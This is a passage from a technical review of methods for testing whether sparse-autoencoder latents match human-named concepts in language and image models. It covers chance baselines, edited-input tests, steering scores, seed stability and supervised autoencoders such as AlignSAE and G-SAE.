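| Changing one attribute | Adding or removing the concept in the input doesn't switch the latent on or off |
| Intervention | Raising the latent's activation doesn't make the model produce the concept |
| Retraining | After training from a different random start, no latent fits the concept |

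### Chance levels and held-out data

In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The largest of m independent values from a normal distribution is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average. The best of m random atoms therefore has a cosine with the concept vector of about

√( (2 ln m) / d )

For 16,384 atoms in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, this is √(19.4/2304) ≈ 0.09. Doubling the number of atoms raises it only to 0.095.

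The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, so it can make a cosine of 0.3 look better than it is. Atoms tend to point in the directions where activation vectors vary most, because training rewards good reconstruction. Differences of class means often point in those directions too, so even an unrelated atom and concept vector can have a high cosine. If all the variance were spread evenly over 100 of the 2,304 dimensions, the formula with d = 100 would give 0.44, and a cosine of 0.3 would be unremarkable.

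It is therefore better to compare the match with random directions that vary in the same way as the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) draws these by estimating the covariance matrix of the activation vectors from 100,000 tokens, sampling vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance, and scaling each one to length 1. One can then test the match by drawing as many vectors as the autoencoder has latents, recording the highest cosine with the concept vector, and repeating this about 100 times. Unless the real atom's cosine is higher than nearly all of these maximums, it is no evidence for the match.

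Scores based on labels can also be high by chance. Suppose ten of 20 images show a concept, and each of 16,384 latents has an independent 50% chance of being active on each image. About three latents would match at least 18 of the 20 labels, although none is related to the concept. With 200 images, the best-scoring latent would match only about 64% of the labels.

A latent that matches a concept only by luck will do no better than chance on new data. Choosing the latent, its threshold and the size of any group on one part of the labelled data, then scoring the match on the rest, exposes such matches. Photographs of the same person, or sentences from the same document, should stay in the same part, because otherwise a latent that responds to one particular person could seem to generalise.

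Repeating the whole selection with shuffled labels and scoring the result on the held-out part gives the chance level for F1. Shuffling preserves how common the concept is, which strongly affects F1. In the earlier example, a latent active on every image had an F1 of about 0.02 for a concept found in 1% of images, but it would have an F1 of 0.667 for a concept found in half of them. A single minimum F1 for a whole ontology would therefore be too lenient for common concepts and too strict for rare ones.

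### An untrained autoencoder as a baseline

A match that scores better than shuffled labels may not be a result of training, because even a random latent can carry information about a concept. An image model gives similar embeddings to similar images, so a random direction will often separate birds from cars somewhat better than chance. Repeating the matching on an autoencoder with random weights shows how much of a match comes from the embeddings and the number of latents alone.

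Klotz and colleagues subtract this baseline in their *adjusted score*, which is the average F1 over all concepts for the trained autoencoder minus the average F1 for an untrained one of the same size, using the same matching rule for both. The adjustment matters most when comparing autoencoders of different sizes. The untrained autoencoder's score rose steadily as its size increased from 128 to 4,096 latents, on both datasets and with both image models. Without the subtraction, larger autoencoders would look better just because they have more latents to choose from.

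The same comparison is worth making for each concept, because an average can hide bad matches. An F1 of 0.5 on a concept indicates a much stronger match if the untrained autoencoder scores 0.1 on that concept than if it scores 0.45.

Klotz and colleagues also checked whether common measures of interpretability could distinguish trained autoencoders from an untrained one and from random activations. Three of the measures had problems:

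- The *monosemanticity score* measures how similar the images that activate a latent are. It barely changed between the three conditions on either dataset.
- The *feature monosemanticity score* trains a predictor to relate latents to labelled attributes. It distinguished the conditions on COCO but not on the bird photographs.
- *CKNNA* measures how well the latents preserve which embeddings are close to each other. It was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

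Random projections often preserve distances fairly well, which makes the CKNNA result less surprising. The monosemanticity score was designed for single latents, and Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that averaging it over a whole autoencoder is their own adaptation. These points don't make either measure useful for checking a match to a named concept. The F1-based matching scores, by contrast, fell clearly in both control conditions.

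#### Stronger baselines

An untrained autoencoder is a fairly easy baseline to beat. Korznikov and colleagues used harder baselines, which train most of the autoencoder but keep one part at or near random values. One version fixes the atoms and another fixes the encoder vectors. A third, the "soft-frozen" version, trains the atoms but keeps each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

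On Gemma-2-2B, the best single latent for a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment, had an accuracy of 0.70 with fixed atoms, the same as in a fully trained autoencoder. With fixed encoder vectors the accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Language models described the soft-frozen latents about as well as ordinary ones, scoring 0.88 on the soft-frozen latents and 0.90 on the ordinary ones. Some latents from these baselines had descriptions like "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

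The soft-frozen result is weaker than it looks, because an atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have changed substantially. An atom of length 1 can have a learned component of length 0.6 perpendicular to that direction, far more than the chance cosine of 0.09. The results with fully fixed atoms are harder to dismiss, although the encoder still learned when each latent should be active.

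Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. If a baseline with fixed atoms has a latent that matches "French text" as well as the trained autoencoder's latent does, the network represents French text, but the match is no evidence that training the autoencoder discovered a direction for it.

Matches for rare concepts need more checking. In a test on artificial data with 3,200 known features of very different frequencies, a TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the features, and three other types recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. An autoencoder may therefore have no latent for a rare concept, as may have happened with "purple underparts" on the bird photographs.

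### Changing one attribute

A latent can pass the first two tests by responding to something that usually accompanies the concept. Klotz and colleagues found a latent whose best match was "sports ball", but the four images that most activated it were all about tennis, and one had no visible ball. Researchers can test for this directly by changing only the concept and checking whether the latent's activation changes. For "smile", they would compare its activation on two photographs that are identical except for the person's expression.

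Natural photographs rarely come in such pairs, so Klotz and colleagues made them with Flux2, an image-editing model. Their *synCUB* dataset contains 2,933 pairs of bird images, covering 43 attributes. In each pair, one attribute changes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted, while the bird's pose and the background stay the same. *synCOCO* contains 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which the edit removes every object of one kind, such as all the umbrellas. It contains no additions because inserting objects often made the scenes unrealistic.

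The editing model made many mistakes. People checked every pair in the final synCOCO dataset, which was drawn from 9,000 candidates. For synCUB, they checked only the pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. In a blind review, they rejected 10.7% of a sample of unflagged pairs, so roughly a tenth of the unflagged pairs may be wrong.

#### TAPAScore

The *targeted attribute perturbation alignment score*, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched latents switch on and off with the attribute. It uses the groups that Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit assigned to each concept, and gives a group the value 1 when it is active and 0 when it isn't. For each pair of images, subtract the group's value before the edit from its value after the edit. Then average over the pairs:

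TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change for the group matched to the added attribute, and Δ_rem is the average change for the group matched to the removed one.

Suppose 100 edits change a plain breast to a spotted one. The group for "spotted breast" is active on 10 images before the edit and 60 after, so Δ_add is 0.5. The group for "plain breast" goes from 70 to 40, so Δ_rem is −0.3. The TAPAScore is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The highest possible score is 2, or 1 for synCOCO, which has only removals. A score near zero is a failure. The untrained autoencoder and random activations scored near zero on both datasets.

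A group that switches on and off for any edit would also be a poor match. Klotz and colleagues therefore measured how often groups changed when the edit concerned a different attribute, and found rates of 12% on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They consider these rates low, but 21% seems high for a monitor. Some of these changes may come from faulty edits or from overlapping attributes, such as the colours of the breast and the underparts.

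Like recall by breed, the test should use the threshold that will apply in practice. With a threshold of zero, a latent whose activation falls from 5 to 0.5 after the smile disappears counts as unchanged.

#### Larger dictionaries match better but respond worse

TAPAScore and the matching score can lead to opposite choices of autoencoder size. For TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP embeddings of birds, the adjusted matching score rose until 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. On everyday scenes, matching improved with size and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents, but three of the four types of autoencoder responded less well to edits beyond that point. One likely explanation is that more latents provide more ways to fit the labels through backgrounds and other things that appear with the concept.

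There were exceptions. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested groups of latents, kept improving on everyday scenes up to 2,048 latents. JumpReLU autoencoders stayed fairly stable on birds, and the declines were generally milder with DINOv2 than with CLIP. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but this advice may not apply to language models. The bird dataset is small, and the reconstruction error on test images rose with size for two types of autoencoder, which suggests overfitting. An autoencoder trained on billions of tokens may be able to use many more latents.

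The same method works for text, where controlled pairs are often easier to make. To test a latent for formality, for example, someone could write the same request formally and informally.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

Editing the input shows whether a latent detects a concept, but we need to change the latent's activation and look at the model's output to find out whether the latent also makes the model express that concept.

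Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately in Gemma 2. They first applied the model's final normalisation and unembedding to each atom, as if it were the final activation vector, and kept the 20 tokens with the highest scores. This technique is called the *logit lens*. The *input score* is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20.

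For the *output score*, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the latent's activation by ten times the largest activation of any latent. They then took the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions and computed

(1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is the increase in this number caused by the intervention. If the intervention makes a listed token the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

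One latent had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary", but its output score was near zero. Raising its activation moderately did nothing useful, and raising it further made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another latent had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". At a suitable strength, it led the model to write about a girl with messy hair. Choosing latents by what activates them would have selected the first and missed the second.

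These cases were typical. In a sample of 100 latents per layer, those in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third mostly had the reverse. The few latents that scored high on both often made the model write words that go with the concept rather than the concept itself. For example, a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

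#### How much the selection helps steering

Arad and colleagues then tested this on AxBench, the steering benchmark from the first section. They steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model first with all the benchmark's latents, then with only those whose output score was at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, original benchmark result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
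| Latents, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports that the selected latents scored two to three times the original benchmark result. But the rerun without selection also scored much higher than the original, perhaps because it used different instructions. Compared with that rerun, selection improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. The benchmark pairs each concept with one latent, so removing a latent also removes its concept, and the remaining concepts may have been easier on average.

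Selecting latents by output score still seems worthwhile for steering, since it needs no labelled data and only one pass through the model per latent. The list of tokens also needs checking against the concept, because a latent can score highly for the wrong words. If no single latent works, nearby ones may help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing only the latents most correlated with a behaviour did not give the best steering, and that latents similar to a classifier's direction for the behaviour were often about as effective.

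A latent with a low output score may still have the right name. The "primary" latent, for example, could be a good monitor for the word "primary". A latent in an early layer may also affect the output through later layers without directly promoting any of the words on its list. A latent that fails this test is unsuitable for steering, but it may still be useful for finding or monitoring a concept.

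#### Interventions need baselines too

Korznikov and colleagues applied their baselines to RAVEL, a test of whether edits to latents can change one fact and leave others alone. For example, replacing some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" should change the country to Japan without changing the language that people speak. (A later section uses a similar swap to test latents trained on chosen concepts.)

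On RAVEL, fully trained autoencoders scored about 0.72–0.74, those with fixed random atoms scored 0.57–0.62, and the soft-frozen version scored 0.78. RAVEL therefore separated trained atoms from completely random ones better than single-latent accuracy did. But a successful edit doesn't prove that the latents involved are the right ones, because the test learns which latents to swap and can succeed by combining many that individually match no concept.

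### Retraining from a different random start

The last test takes the most compute because it requires training another autoencoder on the same data from a different random start. If the match depends on a real structure in the network, the new autoencoder should have a latent similar to the matched one.

A latent found in one training run often has no counterpart in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* counts a latent as shared between two runs if it has the same one-to-one partner by encoder vector and by decoder vector, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for both. By this definition, 42% of latents were shared between two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents per autoencoder, the share was 30%. The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine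 runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Overlap was lower for larger autoencoders and those with more active latents, and it increased with longer training. Autoencoders trained with the sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder's features are reproducible.

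The autoencoders being compared have to start from different random seeds. The public Gemma Scope autoencoders, which many studies of Gemma 2 use, all started from the same seed. The paper on different features suggests that this probably explains some of the good matches between layers that Balagansky and colleagues found with SAE Match.

#### Are unstable latents useless?

A latent that appears in only one run can still be a good detector. One such latent in Pythia responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activations well, with a detection score of 0.865, but its cosine similarity with the latent it was matched to in the other run was only 0.10. The second autoencoder had apparently not learned it. Latents found in both runs had better descriptions on average, but many found in only one run scored well too.

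A latent can detect Supreme Court citations in one autoencoder even if it disappears when the autoencoder is retrained, and held-out labels are enough to test that claim. But its disappearance would make it hard to defend the claim that the network represents Supreme Court citations as a single unit.

For matching, repeating the whole procedure on each new autoencoder is more informative than looking for the same latent. Suppose "dog" has an F1 of about 0.8 in all five runs, with one latent in some runs and a group of three in others. The concept can then be recovered reliably, even though the matching latents differ between runs. If the F1 is 0.8 in one run and 0.2 in the rest, the match from that run may still work as a detector, but it shouldn't be used to draw conclusions about how the network is organised.

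#### More consistent autoencoders

Researchers have tried to make the latents themselves more stable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) points out that learning the same atoms every time isn't enough, because the same atoms can produce different activations.

For example, take the atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.707, 0.707). The vector (2, 1) equals both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + 1.414d₃. Both reconstructions are exact and use two latents, so one autoencoder could activate the second latent on this input while another with the same atoms activates the third. Matching the latents by the cosine similarity of their atoms would then look perfectly stable, even though their activations differ.

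In their theory, this ambiguity nearly disappears if reconstruction is good, the data are varied enough, and atoms that are active together are close to perpendicular. They tried three changes, each added to the one before. The first allows negative activations, so one latent can cover a direction and its opposite. The second penalizes overlap between atoms that are active together, and the third replaces the single encoding step with five. In the table, "atoms" is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms in different runs, and "active latents" is the overlap between the sets of latents active on the same input.

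| Autoencoder | Pythia, atoms | Pythia, active latents | DINOv2, atoms | DINOv2, active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| Five encoding steps added | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

On artificial data, the version with all three changes was almost perfectly stable in the easier of two settings. On real activations it was the least stable of the four, although it had the best reconstructions. The other two versions were more stable than TopK, but a large share of their active latents still differed between runs. They were no better at isolating labelled concepts, with accuracies of 0.906 and 0.907, compared with 0.909 for TopK. A latent that allows negative activations may represent one concept when positive and another when negative,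 so each sign needs its own test.

*Beyond SAEs* removes the encoder. Its method, ConSDL, searches for the best sparse activations for each input separately, and penalises atoms that are active together and too similar. Across four small image and language models, matched atoms from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and their activations had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six existing methods, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best existing method on each measure. The search makes training slower, and the paper leaves models with billions of parameters to future work.

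More consistent latents don't necessarily match a given list of human concepts more closely. A standard autoencoder had one latent for "beer bottle", while ConSDL had five, including separate ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Matching "beer bottle" in ConSDL would therefore require a group of latents.

On artificial data, methods that learned more similar features across runs also recovered the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90. Consistency across runs is therefore a useful signal when the true features are unknown. It can't replace labelled examples, though, because a latent can appear in several runs and still have the wrong name.

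## Training latents to stand for named concepts

Some concepts have no latent that passes these tests, alone or in a group. If labelled examples exist, there are three ways to use them. The first, which takes the least compute, is to train a linear classifier, usually called a *probe*, on the network's activation vectors without using the autoencoder. The second is to fine-tune an existing autoencoder so that a chosen latent follows the labels. The third is to train a new autoencoder with the labels from the start.

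A probe is the best first choice for detecting a concept. Training a latent takes more work, and the main reason to do it is that it also gives you an atom, which you can use to steer the model or to separate the concept from the rest of the activation vector.

### Probes against matched latents

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes with latents on the 113 classification tasks from the first section, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the activation vector at the last token. For the latents, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 whose average activation differed most between the two classes. For the probes, they used logistic regression and four other standard methods on the activation vector itself.

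They then tested whether adding latents to the available methods would help. For each task, they chose the method that scored best on validation data and recorded its score on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score was slightly lower than when latents weren't an option.

Latents brought no average improvement with small training sets, some as small as two examples, even though a classifier with a few meaningful inputs has less room to overfit. They also brought no average improvement with unbalanced classes, and they didn't beat logistic regression on average when some of the labels were wrong.

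Latents also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts, meaning that a random positive example had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a random negative one. On French translations of the prompts, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent is inactive on the French phrase.

Using only the last token may put latents at a disadvantage, since some are active earlier in the text. On 60 of the tasks, the researchers took each latent's maximum over all tokens, and the share of tasks where latents outperformed the probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the probes could also combine information from all tokens.

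Peng and colleagues suggest an explanation. An autoencoder computes its latents from the activation vector, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the vector does, and they usually contain less because reconstruction is imperfect. More broadly, Peng and colleagues argue, as described in the first section, that autoencoders are better suited to finding new concepts than to detecting known ones. They also acknowledge newer results in which latents do well on known concepts, especially when cost matters.

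This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't help much with an ontology, because its concepts already have names. For those concepts, we still need to know whether training with labels can produce latents that do something a probe can't.

### AlignSAE: one reserved latent per concept

*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind SAE-IDF) reserves one latent for each concept in an ontology. The concepts are relations, such as "birth city", and each training question has a label for the relation it is about. The first stage of training fits an ordinary autoencoder to a frozen language model's activation vectors, without labels. The second stage uses the labels to tie each reserved latent to its relation, leaving thousands of other latents free to represent everything else.

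The second stage minimises

L = L_reconstruction + 0.001 L_sparsity + L_binding + 0.01 L_decorrelation + 0.5 L_answer

The first two terms are the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty of an ordinary autoencoder. The other three are new.

*Binding* turns the activations of the reserved latents into probabilities, and penalises a low probability for the correct relation r:

L_binding = −log( exp(hᵣ) / Σₛ exp(hₛ) )

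The sum runs over all reserved latents. With six of them, equal activations give a loss of log 6 = 1.79. If the correct latent has an activation of 3 and the others are at 0, its probability is 20.1/25.1 = 0.80 and the loss is 0.22. Raising one reserved latent's probability lowers the others', which suits questions about one relation at a time but would not suit "dog" and "corgi", because a picture of a corgi should activate both.

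*Decorrelation* sums the squared covariances between every reserved latent and every free one. Without this term, a free latent could also respond to questions about birth cities, and the reserved latent's atom would then contain only part of what the relation contributes. The paper defines the term with correlations in one place and covariances in another. The difference matters because training can lower a covariance just by shrinking the activations.

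*Answer prediction* uses a small network for each relation to predict the first token of the answer from the correct latent's activation. This is meant to make the latent carry information that helps with answering, as well as indicating which relation the question concerns. The loss after training was about 3.4, equivalent to being unsure between 30 equally likely tokens, so Yang and colleagues' claim that the method guarantees each latent predicts the relation's value seems too strong. The activation is a single number, which is probably not enough to identify one of several hundred universities.

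#### Six relations

The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on invented biographies of 1,000 people. The ontology had six relations: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The autoencoder had six reserved latents and 10,000 free ones. Each relation had two question wordings for training and two more for testing, so a latent trained on "Where was she born?" also had to activate on "What is her birth city?"

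At layer 6 of 12, the correct reserved latent was the most active on every question in the standard test set and on 91.2% of questions with new wordings. At layer 0, the figures were 23.8% and 16.5%, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

They then used swaps to test control over the model's answers. A swap adds the atom of a different relation's latent, scaled by α, to the activation vector. It succeeds if the model gives that relation's correct answer for the same person. For example, adding the "university" atom to a question about someone's birth date changed the answer from "24, March, 1964" to "Wesleyan University".

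The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 94.8%, but its detailed results give 84.7%, at a strength of α = 2. The lower figure is more credible because it agrees with the paper's error analysis, which reports 154 failures in about 1,000 trials. The strength needs tuning, since success was 54% at α = 1 and 23% at α = 10. At α = 2, three-quarters of the failures were near misses, with a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong university.

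The ablations remove one term at a time. Each row uses the strength that worked best for that version.

| Version | Correct latent most active, new wordings | Swap success | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.912 | 0.847 | 2 |
| No binding | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| No decorrelation | 0.689 | 0.046 | 10 |
| No answer prediction | 0.172 | 0.720 | 100 |

Without binding, the reserved latents neither detect nor control their relations. Without decorrelation, they usually detect the right relation but have almost no control over the answer, presumably because free latents carry much of the relation. Without answer prediction, they detect relations no better than guessing, but their atoms still change the answer at a much higher strength. That last result is hard to explain, since the binding term was still in place, and is worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

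Skipping the unsupervised first stage raised reconstruction error from 0.026 to 0.041 but barely changed detection on held-out questions, which was 97.0% without the first stage and 95.4% with it. The first stage therefore mainly improves the rest of the dictionary rather than the match between latents and concepts.

#### Twenty and 91 relations

A harder test used 20 relations and two-step questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The model first names the mentor and then the mentor's classmate, and the labels give the relation for each step. The correct reserved latent was the most active at both steps every time, but at most 7.86% of swaps succeeded. With an ordinary autoencoder, 1.5–2.7% succeeded, about the rate expected from naming one of the 60 entities at random. Yang and colleagues think that changing one position in one layer can't redirect a calculation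 that draws on all the earlier tokens.

The largest trial used 91 relations from FB15K, a collection of facts from the knowledge base Freebase. The correct latent was the most active on 98.7% of training questions and 75.7% of questions with new wordings or people, compared with 1.1% for guessing. The two weakest relations had only four and six entities to learn from. These results are good evidence that detection can scale to a larger ontology, but the trial didn't include swaps, so it didn't test whether control can too.

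### G-SAE: a separate label for each latent

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, use a simpler loss in a method called G-SAE. It limits each activation h to the range from 0 to 1 and compares it with the concept's label y, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not:

−y log h − (1 − y) log(1 − h)

Training minimises the average of this term over the reserved latents, plus the reconstruction error. Each concept has its own yes-or-no label, so the latents for "dog" and "corgi" can both be active on the same picture. This loss therefore suits nested concepts better than AlignSAE's does.

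The researchers trained G-SAE on Llama-3-8B with 26 concepts: toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of personal information, such as phone numbers. For every concept, the latent that best predicted it was the one reserved for it. These latents had an average accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.70 for the best latents in an ordinary autoencoder. The ordinary autoencoder needed 41 latents on average to do as well as one G-SAE latent.

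The paper also introduced the feature monosemanticity score, one of the measures that Klotz and colleagues checked against untrained autoencoders. For one concept, the score is

A × (local + global) / 2

where A is the accuracy of the best single latent. The local part is twice the drop in accuracy after removing that latent and using the next best. The global part is 1 minus the average accuracy gained by adding more latents. G-SAE raised the average score from 0.27 to 0.52.

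But the local part averaged only 0.29, so removing the reserved latent lowered accuracy by about 0.15, to roughly 0.7, which is about as good as the best latent in the ordinary autoencoder. Supervision created a better detector but left plenty of information about the concept in other latents. This isn't surprising, because G-SAE has no decorrelation term. Härle and colleagues suggest adding something similar in future work.

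They also tested steering, with a success rate that averages a classifier's score for the concept and a language model's rating of grammar and coherence:

| Method | Less toxicity | More Shakespearean style | Less personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Steering vector from labelled examples | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
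| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

G-SAE had a clear lead for style and personal information, but for toxicity it was hardly better than a simple steering vector. The two methods tied at 0.82 when used to reduce toxicity and add Shakespearean style at the same time.

The paper also has the most direct evidence on whether to fine-tune a trained autoencoder or train one with labels from the start. Fine-tuning gave higher monosemanticity scores on all three datasets, for example 0.49 compared with 0.42 for toxicity. But it gave worse reconstructions, especially for personal information, where the squared error was 0.008 instead of 0.002. Fine-tuning is therefore a good option for someone who already has a trained autoencoder, but the names of its other latents will need checking again afterwards.

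### Training only the decoder

In AlignSAE and G-SAE, the encoder has to learn when each concept is present. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) drops the encoder and uses the labels to determine which concepts are active. Each concept gets ten learned numbers, which are the same in every example that has the concept and zero in every other example. A linear decoder learns to reconstruct the target vectors from these numbers.

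Because a concept's numbers never vary, the decoder always turns them into the same vector v_c, and the reconstruction is the sum of v_c over the concepts present. The method is therefore a linear regression of the vectors being reconstructed on the labels. Unlike a difference of class means, regression can separate the contributions of "smile" and "woman" when they often occur together, as long as both have labels. Ten numbers per concept can't represent anything that one number couldn't, although the paper suggests using more of them to separate concepts more finely.

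The researchers trained the decoder on the embeddings that Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, computes from about 1,500 prompts. They could then edit an image by replacing one concept's vector with another's. For example, they changed a character's hair from brown to blond in scenes where the training prompts never combined blond hair with blue eyes. They checked more than 50 images, and the hair colour had changed correctly in all of them.

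This evidence is preliminary. Changing hair colour may be an easy case, as the paper acknowledges, and some edits also altered other parts of the image. The researchers didn't compare the method with other ways of editing images. The method has no encoder, so it can't detect concepts in a new prompt. The paper describes a version with an encoder, but it multiplies the encoder's output by the labels, so someone would still have to know which concepts are present.

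### Few and noisy labels

All of these methods need a label for every training example, which is often impractical. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, labelled fewer than 0.1% of examples. Their networks were tiny autoencoders that reproduce colours, with four or five internal dimensions, so the results may not carry over to language models. To anchor "red" to one dimension, they labelled about 83 of 96,064 examples. They assigned these labels partly at random, so the same colour could be labelled in one batch but not another.

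The network scales each internal vector z to length 1. For labelled examples, the loss includes 1 − z · v, where v is a direction chosen in advance for "red". A second term keeps the vectors of all examples spread out by penalising the average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs. Because the power is high, only near-duplicates repel each other. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 adds 0.37 to the sum being averaged, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds almost nothing.

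All 60 training runs put red in the intended place. The researchers then removed red in two ways and reported results for a model they had selected because interventions on it were precise. Subtracting the component along v raised the error on red from 0 to 0.28 and left the other colours unchanged. Permanently deleting the dimension raised the error on red by 0.33 but also raised the error on cyan by 0.34, because other colours had been free to use the same dimension.

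Adding terms that push all examples away from the "red" dimension solved this problem. Only the labelled examples were also pulled toward it, and deleting the dimension then affected red but not cyan. The extra terms need no labels and, like AlignSAE's decorrelation term, keep other information out of the reserved space. This matters as much as attracting the concept to that space.

### Does the model use what the latent detects?

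A supervised latent may reflect the labels rather than anything the model uses. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that AlignSAE's one-to-one mapping is a product of the training objective and need not match how the model itself organises the relations.

If the activation vectors for six relations form six tight clusters, a linear classifier can usually separate any group of clusters from the rest. Someone could therefore train an accurate latent for "birth date or employer", although there is no obvious reason for the model to represent those two as a unit. Training reserved latents on invented concepts like this one would be a useful control. If those latents were as accurate as the latents for real concepts, accuracy would not be evidence of which concepts the model uses.

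The failure at layer 0 shows that labels can't produce a match unless the activation vectors contain the relevant information. But a model can contain information that it doesn't yet use. When Yang and colleagues followed GPT-2 as it learned the two-step questions, the reserved latents identified the relations well before the model could reliably answer new questions.

Swaps are better evidence because they test the effect on the answer. The results with six relations show that the atoms can control what the model says, but those with 20 relations show that perfect detection doesn't guarantee control. A probe in the same experiment also identified the relation almost perfectly, but steering with its weights worked less well than steering with AlignSAE's atoms. This comparison somewhat favours AlignSAE, since a classifier's weights are designed for detection. A difference of class means would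 have been a fairer baseline.

Even a successful swap shows only that adding the atom affects the model's output. A more direct test would subtract the reserved latent's contribution from the model's activations on questions about its relation, then check whether the model stops answering those questions correctly while still answering questions about other relations correctly.

This objection applies less to Sparse Concept Anchoring because it trains the network itself. The decoder needs the anchored dimension to reproduce red, so if that dimension is deleted, the decoder can no longer reproduce red. AlignSAE and G-SAE instead attach an autoencoder to a frozen model, which produces its answers without using the latents.

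The labels can also be misleading. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one latent could distinguish human text from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while human texts more often ended in a space. A latent trained on those labels might well learn the same shortcut, and a score that relies on the same labels wouldn't expose it. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) points out that the feature monosemanticity score needs concept labels, so it has this limitation.

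Ordinary latents can help find labelling errors. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues compared a probe trained on the original labels with a single latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. The two were about equally accurate overall, judged by the majority vote, but the latent did considerably better on the disputed sentences. Before training a latent on a set of labels, it is worth rechecking the examples where the labels disagree with the best latent in an ordinary autoencoder.

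## Supervising latents when labels are coarser than the features

The training methods in the last section work best when each label describes exactly what its latent should detect, but available labels are often coarser. A drug-safety team may know which reports mention a side effect but not which words mention it. A photo collection may label every dog "dog" without specifying the breed.

The reports and the photographs pose different problems. Each report label applies to a whole document, while the latent applies to a word, so training has to locate the concept within the document. The photograph labels name a broader category than the latent should represent, which training has to divide. More labelled reports can help with the first problem, but more photographs labelled "dog" may not help separate the breeds at all.

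### Labels on whole documents

*Multiple-instance learning* is machine learning from labels on groups of items. Each group is called a *bag* and its items are called *instances*, so here a report is a bag and its words are instances. The usual assumption is that a bag is positive exactly when at least one of its instances is. Under this assumption, if a report lacks the label, none of its words express the concept, but if it has the label, we don't know which of its words do.

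To train a latent on such labels, give each word i a score pᵢ between 0 and 1, for example by applying a sigmoid to the encoder's output. Then combine the word scores into one score P for the document, and compare P with the document's label. The rule for combining them is called *pooling*. Three common rules are:

- the mean, P = (1/n) Σ pᵢ
- the maximum, P = max pᵢ
- noisy-OR, P = 1 − Π (1 − pᵢ)

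Noisy-OR is the probability that at least one word has the concept, if the scores are independent probabilities.

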